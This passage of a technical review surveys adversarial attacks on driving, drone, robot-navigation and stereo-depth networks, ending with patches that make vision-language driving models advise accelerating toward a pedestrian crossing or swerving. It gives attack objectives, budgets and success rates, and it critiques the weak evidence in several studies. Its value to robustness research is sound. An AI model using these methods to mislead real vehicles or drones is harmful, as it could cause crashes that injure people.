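The 14 clips contain 436 frames, and Zhang and colleagues scored each pattern only on the clip it was made for. A CILRS clip has at most 66 frames, while its pattern has 52,800 adjustable values. With that many values, a pattern can affect every frame even if the frames have nothing in common.

A linear approximation shows how. Suppose that the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_N$ for the frames of a clip are all perpendicular to one another and have the same length. The pattern

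$$\tau = c\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_N)$$

shifts the output by the same amount on each frame. For a fixed Euclidean length of the pattern, this shift is $1/\sqrt{N}$ of what the best image-specific perturbation would achieve. That is 26% for a clip of 15 frames and 12% for one of 66. On a new frame with a gradient perpendicular to all of these, the pattern would have no effect at all. With 10,000 images the share would fall to 1%, which is why success on a large and varied set is much better evidence that a network responds to the same directions everywhere.

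The gradients of neighbouring frames probably are similar. The red-light clip was the longest, yet it produced the largest steering errors on both CILRS and CILR, perhaps because a car waiting at a light sees almost the same picture throughout. Computing a pattern on the first half of a clip and testing it on the second could separate the two explanations. A later attack, *Off the Rails* (2026), computes one pattern from several driving scenarios, though that pattern barely transfers between model families.

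In six of the seven simulated clips, the car stops for a vehicle, a pedestrian or a red light. A steering error has little effect on a stationary car, so the error in acceleration is more worrying in these scenes. In a closed loop, the acceleration would make the car move off, and the steering error would then turn it. But this would change the view and the measured speed, which CILRS and CILR receive as a separate input. The open-loop test kept both as they were in the recording.

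Some evidence suggests that an attack's effect on a network's output can be a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is. The study that introduced Perturbation Attack fed the output of attacked object detectors to a path planner and found that losses in detection accuracy did not match losses in driving safety. The perturbations often produced ghost objects at the roadside, which sharply lowered the detector's accuracy but barely affected the planned path. An end-to-end network has no separate planner that could ignore such errors, so this result does not directly apply to one.

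The attack had a weaker effect on real video, even though Zhang and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 5 in real clips and only up to 2 in simulated ones. The steering error for MotionTransformer on real clips was an eighth of that for CILRS on simulated clips. Two of the seven real clips accounted for more than 60% of the total error, and the other five averaged 1.9°. No network was tested on both kinds of video, so it is unclear whether the real images or the different network made the attack harder.

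MotionTransformer's second input may be part of the reason. One branch of the network processes ordinary frames, and another processes optical flow, the map of motion between frames. Zhang and colleagues left the flow maps unchanged, and they suggest that this made the network harder to mislead. An attack on the images can still affect how the network uses motion, because Oinar and Kim designed the image branch to determine which moments in the motion sequence receive most weight.

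In a car, software would normally calculate the flow from the camera frames the attacker has altered. A fixed pattern does not move from frame to frame, so in smooth areas such as sky or clean asphalt it might look like stationary texture. The search did not account for this effect, which could make the attack stronger or weaker. The 3.54° figure applies only to an attacker who can alter the pictures without altering the flow calculated from them.

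## Universal perturbations against drones, indoor robots and depth estimation

A lane-keeping network can often recover from a small error, because the next image shows the car drifting and the network steers back. Obstacle-avoidance networks may output a collision probability, a distance map or a choice of movement. A false alarm makes the robot stop or turn unnecessarily, but a missed obstacle is much more serious because it can cause a crash, which no later correction can undo. An attack that hides obstacles also suppresses the output that would normally trigger a correction.

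### DroNet's two outputs

*DroNet* (Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues, 2018) presented a network that flies a drone through city streets using a single camera. According to the University of Zurich, where the team worked, the network has eight layers and computes a steering angle and a collision probability from each image. The steering data came from recordings made by cars. Those recordings had no collision labels, so the team collected a second dataset by riding around Zurich with a camera mounted on a bicycle, as IEEE Spectrum's *AI-Powered Drone Mimics Cars and Bikes to Navigate Through City Streets* reports. The drone's speed depends on the collision probability and falls to zero when a crash seems likely.

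Suppose a drone's speed falls linearly from its maximum to zero as the predicted collision probability rises from 0 to 1. If an attack lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 in front of a wall, the drone speeds up from 10% to 60% of its maximum. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the drone needs 36 times the distance to stop. An equally large change in the other direction only slows the drone down.

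Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind *DeepTest*, attacked DroNet with image-specific perturbations in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Their attacker knows the network's parameters and alters the camera images as they travel over Wi-Fi. Marcello (2025) reproduced their algorithms and results in seminar slides with the same title.

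The faster of their two attacks takes about 0.1 seconds per image. It calculates the rates $J_1$ and $J_2$ at which the steering and the collision probability change with each pixel, and selects the pixels with the largest $|J_1|+|J_2|$. It then lowers each selected pixel by a fixed amount if $J_1+J_2$ is negative, and raises it by the same amount otherwise. This pushes up the sum of the two outputs, so the attack is better suited to causing false alarms than to hiding obstacles. In the slides' example, the collision probability goes from 0 to 1.

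The slower attack takes about 7.4 seconds per image and looks for the smallest change that moves the outputs by at least $\tau$:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|F(x')-F(x)\|_2 \ge \tau.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and $F$ the pair of outputs.

| Required change $\tau$ | Perturbation's length as a share of the image's | Average change in output | Success rate |
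|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.12 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 10.9% | 0.28 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 0.52 | 98.5% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 0.72 | 93.7% |
| 1.0 | 24.9% | 0.90 | 89.2% |

Tian and colleagues call this attack targeted, but $\tau$ sets only the size of the change. A change of 0.5 could mean that the collision probability fell from 0.9 to 0.4, that it rose by the same amount, or that only the steering prediction changed. The success rates therefore don't show how often DroNet would have missed an obstacle.

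The perturbations were also large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited theirs to about 4% of an average image's norm, less than the 5.6% needed here for the smallest change in output. The description of the altered images as imperceptible is hard to accept for the bottom rows of the table. Each step of the algorithm as Marcello gives it works only on the change in output, and none shrinks the perturbation, which may explain the perturbations' size.

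Both attacks are image-specific, and these results come from stored images.

### One pattern for a whole journey

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims the first attack on a drone controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The paper is mainly about detecting such attacks. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Attack*, used a universal perturbation against reinforcement-learning agents that had to reach a given point in a simulated building.

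They described the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The trained policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action. A constant perturbation $\delta$ changes what the robot sees but not where it is, so the robot chooses its action from $\pi(a\mid s+\delta)$ while the building responds to the true $s$. The attacker wants the pattern that minimises the total reward,

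$$J_\delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta), \quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An ordinary universal attack would collect images from undisturbed trips and make the robot's preferred action less likely in each of them. This has two weaknesses. Once the pattern starts to work, the robot goes elsewhere and sees different images, as a car does when a billboard pushes it off its recorded path. The ordinary attack also gives every image equal weight, although a wrong turn at a doorway may matter far more than one in an open room. Ying and colleagues proved that the gradient of the true objective accounts for both:

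$$\nabla_\delta J_\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta \log\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\Big].$$

The average runs over the states and actions that occur under attack. $Q_\delta(s,a)$ is the robot's expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the attack continues. Moving $\delta$ against this gradient makes the most valuable actions less likely. Reinforcement learning commonly uses the same formula to train a policy, but adjusts the network's parameters to increase the reward.

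The attacker doesn't know $Q_\delta$ and has to estimate it. Ying and colleagues proposed two methods. Both run a few trips with the current pattern, update the pattern and repeat.

Reward UAP (for "universal adversarial perturbation") adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action and uses the sum as that action's weight:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\sum_i\sum_t \hat R^i_t\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t+\delta), \qquad \hat R^i_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}r^i_{t'}.$$

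Here $i$ is the trip number, $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker must be able to read the rewards, which in this task depend on the robot's distance from the goal. A variant uses the value function from the robot's own training as the estimate.

The only feedback Trajectory UAP needs is whether the robot reached its goal. If a trip reaches the goal at step $T$, the action at step $t$ gets weight $\gamma^{T-t}$, and if the trip fails, all its actions get weight zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last action has weight 1 and an action 100 steps earlier has weight about 0.37. The search therefore uses only successful trips to update the pattern, and it stops improving the pattern once every sampled trip fails.

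Unlike Wu and colleagues' algorithm for steering networks, both methods end by scaling the pattern to use the whole budget.

### Loss of navigation success

The tests used publicly released agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. One kind of agent took colour images as input and the other took depth images. Each trip allowed up to 500 actions, and the team computed each pattern from only five trips. The table gives the share of trips that reached the goal, out of 100 on Habitat's own test scenes, 994 on the Gibson dataset and 495 on Matterport3D.

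| Input and scenes | No attack | Ordinary universal | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat test | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Colour, Gibson | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Colour, Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Depth, Habitat test | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Depth, Gibson | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

A single constant pattern severely disrupted navigation in most of these conditions. The evidence that the two new methods, Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP, improve on the ordinary attack is weaker. They clearly beat it for depth images on Gibson, but in most other conditions the ordinary attack did about as well, and on Matterport3D with colour images it left no successful trips. Reward UAP improved with more data. Its pattern computed from 15 trips cut success with depth images on the Habitat test scenes to 16%, compared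 with 49% for the ordinary attack and 47% for Trajectory UAP.

Ying and colleagues also did not count collisions, so the failed trips cannot be read as crashes. A robot that turns in circles until it runs out of actions fails just as one that keeps hitting a wall does. The average reward suggests that the patterns caused different kinds of failure. On Matterport3D with colour images, almost no trips succeeded under either pattern, but the average reward was 0.24 with the ordinary pattern and −2.54 with Reward UAP. The robots may have strayed further from the goal under Reward UAP.

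Ying and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change to 0.5 for colour images and 0.03 for depth images, but did not state the scale of the values. A change of 0.5 would be smaller than the smallest step in an 8-bit image if values ran from 0 to 255, but half the full range, and plainly visible, if they ran from 0 to 1. The team also did not report a test with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the computed pattern rather than the size of the change.

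They suggested that a sticker on the sensor could produce the pattern in practice. Every test, however, added it digitally.

### A patch carried by another drone

An attacker who can't reach the camera has to place something in its view. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed attaching a printed patch to a second drone, which could hold it wherever it would do the most harm. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network that a palm-sized drone uses to follow a person. The network estimates the person's position in three dimensions and the direction they face from a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels. The drone moves to keep the person in view, so an attacker who controls the estimate can steer the drone.

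The method looks for one patch $P$ and several placements $T_1,\dots,T_K$. Each placement is meant to make the network report a different false position $\bar p_k$, wherever the real person is. The search minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C\in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar p_k - f\big(\mathrm{place}(C,P,T_k)\big)\big\|_2,$$

where $S$ is the set of training images, $f$ is the network, and "place" pastes the patch into image $C$ at the size and position given by $T_k$. The patch is universal over the images, and the attacker chooses between false positions by moving it. The search leaves out rotation because an ordinary drone can't hold a tilt while hovering.

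Hanfeld and colleagues compared several search methods. Joint optimisation adjusts the patch and its placements together. Split optimisation improves the patch first and then the placements, trying 20 starting points for each to avoid a poor result. A hybrid starts with joint optimisation and then refines the placements. All three outperformed an earlier method that kept random placements fixed. With two false positions, the hybrid's error on unseen images was 42% lower than joint optimisation's, but the hybrid took about 30 times as long.

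The errors were small. The best results for different starting patches ranged from 0.024 to 0.099, which are sums of distances in metres if the formula is taken at face value. Hanfeld and colleagues concluded that starting from a picture of a face helps. Two of their three faces did better than random noise, and the third did about the same (0.052 against 0.053).

One patch worked well for up to four false positions. With more than four, the error rose for positions that were rare in the network's training data, such as a person far above or below the drone. Their rarity apparently made it hard to get the network to output them.

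This first study used only recorded images. The follow-up, by Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, added 2,116 images from their own laboratory and included real flights. It also allowed several patches, one on each side of the attacking drone. If $L_{m,k}$ is the error of patch $m$ for false position $k$, the search minimises

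$$\sum_{m} \frac{e^{-L_{m,k}}}{\sum_{j} e^{-L_{j,k}}}\,L_{m,k}$$

for each position. The patch that already does best for a position gets the most weight there, so different patches can specialise. Three patches gave a much lower error than one, and five were only slightly better than three.

The drone's small processor runs a quantised version of the network, whose parameters have been rounded to integers, so patches could be tested for transfer between two closely related networks. With joint optimisation, a patch computed on the original network had an error of 0.052 on the quantised one, close to the 0.046 of a patch computed on the quantised network itself. With split optimisation, the errors were 0.192 and 0.048, so split optimisation had fitted the patch much more closely to the exact parameters of the network it was computed on.

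### What happened in flight

In flight, the attacking drone chose one of two patches and one of five false positions. For each combination, its program calculated where the victim would go if the network reported exactly that position. The drone selected the combination that would bring the victim closest to the intended path, then flew to the matching spot and turned the chosen patch towards the victim's camera.

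The intended path was a smooth curve that moved sideways within half a metre of its centre. When the victim followed a person with no attacking drone present, its average distance from this path was 0.57 metres. The distance was 0.47 metres with the attacking drone and no person, and 0.34 metres with both. Hanfeld and colleagues attributed the size of the errors to drag on the patch, which kept the attacking drone from moving fast.

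These figures are weak evidence of control. If the path swung evenly from side to side, a victim drone hovering still at its centre would have been about 0.32 metres away on average, slightly closer than the 0.34 metres of the best flight. That result was also partly due to the person, because in the second half of the flight the drone went back to tracking the person, whose movement happened to take it nearer the intended path. The flights do show that a patch could draw the drone away from the person it was following, but the team reported no flight with an unoptimised patch for comparison.

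### Making a scene look closer

Many robots measure distance by stereo, the method that DAVE's designers had given up. The shift of a point between the left and right images, in pixels, is called its disparity. The distance to the point is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 2 means 175 metres and a disparity of 50 means 7 metres.

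Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, showed that image-specific perturbations could distort the disparities computed by stereo networks. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, then computed universal ones, with one pattern for the left image and another for the right. The method goes through a set of image pairs. For each pair it calculates the gradient of the network's error with respect to both images, adds a small step to each pattern and clips the values to the budget. As in the attack by Wu and colleagues, the network's own output on clean images serves as the reference. (The published algorithm starts from empty patterns, so it would meet the zero gradient that Wu and colleagues avoided, and the working version presumably differs in some detail.)

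Berger and colleagues' most effective patterns repeated a single tile of 64 by 64 pixels across the image, with the tile's gradient averaged over all 40 positions. Because the tile has to work at every position, it should do better on scenes with a different layout than a full-size pattern, which can adapt to the road at the bottom of the training images and the sky at the top.

They computed the patterns on KITTI, a set of street recordings, for three networks: AANet, DeepPruner and PSMNet. The table gives the share of pixels with a wrong disparity on separate KITTI images. A disparity usually counts as wrong if it is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. The budgets are on a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.02 is about 5 steps on the scale of 0 to 255.

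| Network | No attack | Own pattern, budget 0.005 | Own pattern, budget 0.02 | AANet's pattern, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.5% | 7.6% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| DeepPruner | 1.3% | 8.9% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| PSMNet | 4.3% | 29.0% | 87.7% | 61.7% |

Random noise within the same budgets had almost no effect on any of the networks.

The patterns transferred far better between stereo networks than between steering networks. AANet's pattern damaged DeepPruner's output almost exactly as much as DeepPruner's own pattern did. Patterns made on KITTI also worked on FlyingThings3D, a set of artificial scenes, against versions of the networks trained on other data. When the type of network was the same, they raised the average disparity error there from about 1.3 pixels to between 9.5 and 18.9. Transfer did depend on the pair of networks, since DeepPruner's pattern raised AANet's error to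 only 4.5 pixels. Stereo networks may share more weaknesses than steering networks do because they all have to find matching points in two images.

The perturbations made scenes appear much closer to the camera. The most common disparity rose from about 2 pixels to about 50, and PSMNet's outputs had another peak at about 110. Berger and colleagues did not explain these values, but the two peaks are about one 64-pixel tile apart. The repeating pattern may create false matches at the same shift across the whole image, and also at a shift one tile larger.

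For a robot, this is mostly the less dangerous error, because it creates obstacles where there are none. The largest errors were in the sky (73% of pixels) and vegetation (59%), which have large uniform areas with little to match. Cars (17%) and trucks (14%) were the least affected, so most real obstacles stayed at roughly the right distance. The error measure also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. With the cameras in the earlier example, 3 extra pixels move a point from 175 to 70 metres away, but a point at 7 metres only to 6.6 metres.

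PSMNet was the most vulnerable network. It stacks the features of both images and relies on later layers to match them, whereas DeepPruner, which is otherwise similar, has a component that compares image regions directly. AANet also makes direct comparisons and uses deformable convolutions, filters that can shift their sampling points towards similar parts of the image. With 25 of these filters added to PSMNet, its error under a new pattern computed for the modified network was 52.1%, down from 87.7%. Removing them from AANet raised its error to 54.3%. Adding both direct comparisons and deformable convolutions to PSMNet also made it about 70% more robust to ordinary noise, blur and compression, so in this case the same changes helped against both the attack and natural faults.

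*DispBench* (2025), which benchmarks stereo networks under common image corruptions, concluded that these networks are not yet safe for real-world use.

### Single cameras and rough ground

A network that estimates depth from one camera has no second image to match, so it has to rely on cues such as the apparent size of familiar objects. The stereo results do not apply directly to such networks, because the stereo patterns work by spoiling the match between two images. The data-free method of Mopuri and colleagues does cover single-camera networks. Overestimating distance would be the dangerous error. If a pattern multiplied every estimated distance by 1.5, a robot programmed to brake 10 metres from an obstacle would start braking at 6.7 metres. At 5 metres per second, it would start braking two thirds of a second late.

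Berger and colleagues suggested that a filter over the lens could carry a universal pattern, much like the sticker Ying and colleagues had in mind, but they did not build one. A filter so close to the lens would normally be out of focus, and a stereo pair would need two filters aligned with each other.

None of these experiments used an off-road vehicle, and results from streets and buildings may not carry over to rough ground. The robot that Hadsell and colleagues entered in LAGR, for example, had a long-range classifier that learned from stereo labels as it drove. If a pattern made the stereo system label nearby open ground as an obstacle, the classifier would learn from the false labels and apply them to ground further away. The effect could continue after the pattern was gone, until the robot had collected enough correct labels to replace the false ones.

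## Attacks on trajectory planners and vision-language driving models since 2022

Unlike the steering networks in the earlier attacks, newer end-to-end models plan a path several seconds ahead, and many combine views from several cameras. Researchers therefore measure how much an attack changes the model's output and also count how often the simulated car crashes or leaves the road.

UniAD and VAD, the planners that often collided with aggressive vehicles, first convert camera images into a bird's-eye view, a top-down map of features. Modules then locate road users and lane lines, predict how the road users will move, and plan a path. The modules pass internal features to one another, and engineers train the whole system together.

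Generative planners start with a set of candidate paths. A component called the scoring head scores each path, and the planner returns the one with the highest score. Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model. They describe the scene in words and recommend an action, such as braking for a pedestrian.

### Noise between modules and noise in the image

*Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (2024) took advantage of UniAD's linked modules. The attack adds noise at the points where one module passes its output to the next. If $m_k$ is module $k$, $h_k$ its output and $n_k$ the added noise, then

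$$h_k = m_k(h_{k-1}) + n_k.$$

Suppose a chain has four modules and each doubles any disturbance it receives. Noise of size 1 added after the first module reaches the planned path with size 8, and noise of the same size added after the second and third modules can contribute another 4 and 2. An attacker who alters only the camera image has to rely on whatever disturbance the first module passes on.

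Accounts of the effect on the planned path differ. According to Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the errors accumulated into severe planning deviations. *Off the Rails* lists the same work among studies that stopped at damage to perception. Either way, the attacker has to write to the network's internal data while it runs, so the attack is more useful for finding fragile modules than for modeling a likely intruder.

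Zeng and colleagues' own attack changes the image, but not by adding a pattern to the pixels. An encoder first compresses the image into a short code. The attack then uses flow matching, a method of generating images in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise towards a realistic picture. It runs this process backwards to find the noise $z$ that corresponds to the code, and makes two small changes on the way forward again:

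$$z_{\text{adv}} = (z+\delta_z) - \big(u(z+\delta_z)+\delta_u\big).$$

Here $u$ is the learned velocity, $\delta_z$ changes the starting point and $\delta_u$ changes the velocity. A decoder turns $z_{\text{adv}}$ into the altered image. Because the process takes a single step, changing the velocity has the same effect as shifting the final code by $-\delta_u$. Zeng and colleagues limit every value of $\delta_z$ and $\delta_u$ to 0.03, but this limit applies to the code and doesn't cap how much any pixel can change.

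The search runs for 50 rounds, each pushing the features inside the target's Transformer further from their values on the clean image. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the image, where the road usually is, and to the regions the Transformer relies on most. Each perturbation is computed for a single image, which takes about 6.7 seconds.

One attack targeted TransFuser, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, and SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model. It counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed from its lane by more than a set distance, so its success rates are not collision rates. It succeeded on 88.2% of TransFuser's ordinary highway scenes, 87.1% of SimLingo's daytime scenes and 86.0% of its night scenes. A colour-based attack reached 97.1% on the same TransFuser scenes but visibly distorted the images. On a similarity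 scale where 1 means identical, its images scored about 0.2, compared with 0.88 for the first attack.

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm uses the gradients of the target's own Transformer, and calculating those requires its parameters. They nonetheless call the attack grey-box and say that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. That can be true only when the attacker computes the images on one model and tries them on another.

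### How an attack misleads a scoring head

*Off the Rails* targets the last step of a generative planner. Suppose the planner chooses the higher-scoring of two candidate paths. One slows down behind the car ahead, ends 10 metres away and scores 2.0. The other keeps its speed, ends 30 metres away and scores 1.9. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by the same amount makes the planner switch to the faster path, which moves the endpoint by 20 metres. In a network like DAVE-2, by contrast, a small disturbance usually changes the continuous output only slightly.

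This sudden switch makes it hard to calculate the perturbation. Until the scores cross, a small change to the image doesn't change the selected path at all, so the gradient is zero. The attack therefore works on a weighted average of all the candidates,

$$\hat\tau_\beta = \sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\;\tau^{(v)},$$

where $\tau^{(v)}$ is candidate path $v$, $\ell_v$ is its score, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. With $\beta = 1$, the two paths above have weights of 0.525 and 0.475, and the average ends 19.5 metres ahead. Increasing that distance shifts weight to the faster path, which wins as soon as the average passes 20 metres. The attack uses the average only for calculating gradients, and the planner still makes its choice in the usual way.

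The DERAIL attack tries to increase the sum of three terms that describe bad driving. The forward term rewards a path that runs far ahead with little sideways movement, as when a car ignores the vehicle in front. The sideways term rewards sideways movement, including the largest single excursion. The braking term rewards slow progress and abrupt changes of speed. These goals partly conflict, and the ablation tests suggest that the braking term contributed little. Without the forward term, DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack fell from 63% to 41%. Without the sideways term, its rate of leaving the road fell from 41% to 4%. Removing the braking term slightly raised the collision rate for three of the four planners.

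The drop in driving score depended heavily on the attack's objective. With the same budget and number of steps, an attack that maximised DiffusionDrive's own training loss lowered its driving score by 34%, compared with 60% for DERAIL. An attack that only pushed the image features away from their clean values had no effect on that planner. On two driving logs, DERAIL's gradients partly aligned with those of a separate measure of collision (average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.50), while the training-loss attack's gradients were almost perpendicular to the collision measure's gradients.

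The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Let $m$ be the gap between the scores of the safe path and a dangerous one, and $L$ the fastest rate at which a score can change with the image features $Z$. The paper proves a theorem about the condition

$$\|\Delta Z\| > \frac{m}{2L}$$

and describes it as sufficient to switch the paths. The reasoning shows only that the condition is necessary. No smaller change in the features can cause a switch, but a larger one may still fail if it moves the scores the wrong way. The paper's other bounds are also upper limits on the possible damage, so they can't show that a planner is fragile.

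### The NAVSIM score and the digital attack

The researchers tested four planners on recorded drives from NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. The planner receives images from three cameras and plans one path. A simulator then drives a virtual car along it and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\big(w_1\,\text{progress}+w_2\,\text{time to collision}+w_3\,\text{comfort}+w_4\,\text{direction}\big).$$

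NC is 0 if the car causes a collision and 1 if it does not, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Either failure reduces the whole score to zero. The planner computes its path from one recorded moment and gets no feedback on where that path takes the car. In this respect the test is open-loop, although the simulator does move the car and *Off the Rails* describes the evaluation as closed-loop.

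For the main digital attack, the researchers computed a new perturbation for each scene. They altered only the front camera's image and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Planner | Candidate paths | Score, clean | Score, attacked | Collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
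| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

DiffusionDrive refines its 20 candidate paths in two steps with a diffusion model, which generates paths by removing noise. The other three planners, all from the GTRS family, score a large fixed library of paths. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also have scoring heads that predict collisions and road departures, but these heads use the same attacked image features.

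The paper reports a 100% success rate for all four planners, but it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. The figure therefore means very little, and the collision rates are much better evidence. In the later patch tests, even patches of random colours succeeded by that definition in 42% to 55% of cases.

GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose from 11% to 30% even when the perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 2, the limit used in the red-light experiment. The rate reached 51% with a limit of 8, and 54% with limits of 16 and 32.

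### One pattern for every frame, and one patch

The researchers also computed a single universal perturbation for each planner and added it to every front-camera frame. In another attack, they computed a patch and pasted it digitally onto the nearest vehicle, between 5 and 10 metres ahead. The table gives the percentage by which each attack lowered the driving score. These two digital attacks were tested on fewer scenes than the other patches, so only large differences between the two groups are informative.

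| Planner | New perturbation for each frame | One universal pattern | Computed patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8% | 41.9% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8% | 75.6% | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1% | 50.8% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.6% | 28.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The universal pattern kept 60% to 100% of the strength of the frame-by-frame attack, and slightly exceeded it against GTRS-DP. The researchers attribute the GTRS-DP result to a direction in the planner's feature space that works on most frames. As with *UniAda*, a perfect frame-by-frame search with the same budget would have done at least as well on its own objective. Either 20 steps must have been too few, or the three-part objective must not track the driving score exactly. The paper does not say whether the universal patterns were tested on scenes other than those used to compute them.

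The patches are universal in a narrower sense, because each was computed for one driving log and scored on the same log. Like the billboards in *DeepBillboard*, each patch had to work only along a single recorded drive. The patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random patch raised it to 2.2%.

The patches reduced GTRS-Dense's score by only 3.3%, while the frame-by-frame attack reduced it by nearly half. The researchers conclude that the small loss reflects the difficulty of making one patch work in many scenes, not general robustness. The result indeed doesn't show robustness, but having to use a fixed pattern can't fully explain the small loss, because the universal digital pattern also had to work on every frame without adapting and reduced the score by 28%. The difference is larger for GTRS-DP, which lost 75.6% to the universal pattern and 2.9% to the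 patch.

The area the attacker controls probably matters more. The digital pattern alters the entire front view, including the road and lane markings. The patch can use any colours, but it is half the height and half the width of the rectangle around one car, so it covers only a quarter of that rectangle and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

The averages also obscure large differences between drives, so a driver's risk would depend heavily on which road had the patch. On one log that the paper examines separately, the patch lowered GTRS-Dense's score by 26% and raised its collision rate from 8.3% to 33.3%. All the collision rates for that log are multiples of one twelfth, so collisions probably rose from one scene to four out of twelve.

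### Patches that change a vision-language model's advice

An attacker can also target a vision-language model's text output. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) tests three driving models that connect vision to language differently. Dolphins gives its language model access to the image features while it generates text. OmniDrive uses a small network to convert the features into the language model's format. LeapVAD first identifies the critical objects in the scene, then uses a fast process for routine decisions and a slow one for complex reasoning.

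The team built two scenes in CARLA. In the first, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h while someone is on it, and the patch fills a one-square-metre advertisement on a bus shelter. In the second, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch fills a billboard 2 metres wide. For the first scene, the team searched for a patch that would make the model's output resemble advice to accelerate because the road is clear. For the second, the target was advice to turn right.

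The black-box search began with random noise. In each of 150 rounds, it tried small random changes in 20 directions and kept a weighted mix of those that brought the model's answer closer to the target sentence, as measured by a separate text encoder. The researchers sampled an image every half-second during each approach, or 8 to 12 frames per run, and counted a success whenever the model recommended the unsafe action.

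| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | With patch, crossing | With patch, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

The longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or at least three seconds. A filter that required the same advice for three to five frames would therefore have accepted the bad advice.

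The increase over the first column is large, but it compares a computed patch with no patch, rather than with a patch of plain noise. That control is especially important here because the search tried only 3,000 random directions in total, while the smaller patch has 786,432 colour values. The paper also gives the size of the random changes as 0.1 on a range of 0 to 255, far below the smallest step a display can show, so the real setting was presumably different.

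### Transfer between vision-language models

In an earlier paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested each model's patch on the other two models in the same two scenes. The table gives the success rates at the crossing.

| Patch computed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
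|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The highway results are similar, with transferred patches succeeding 62% to 74% of the time. Transfer between steering networks was usually far weaker. In *Off the Rails*, a universal pattern computed for GTRS-DP lowered that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09 but lowered GTRS-Dense's only from 0.86 to 0.78, even though both planners use the same type of image encoder. The pattern had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive, which uses a different encoder and lower-resolution images.

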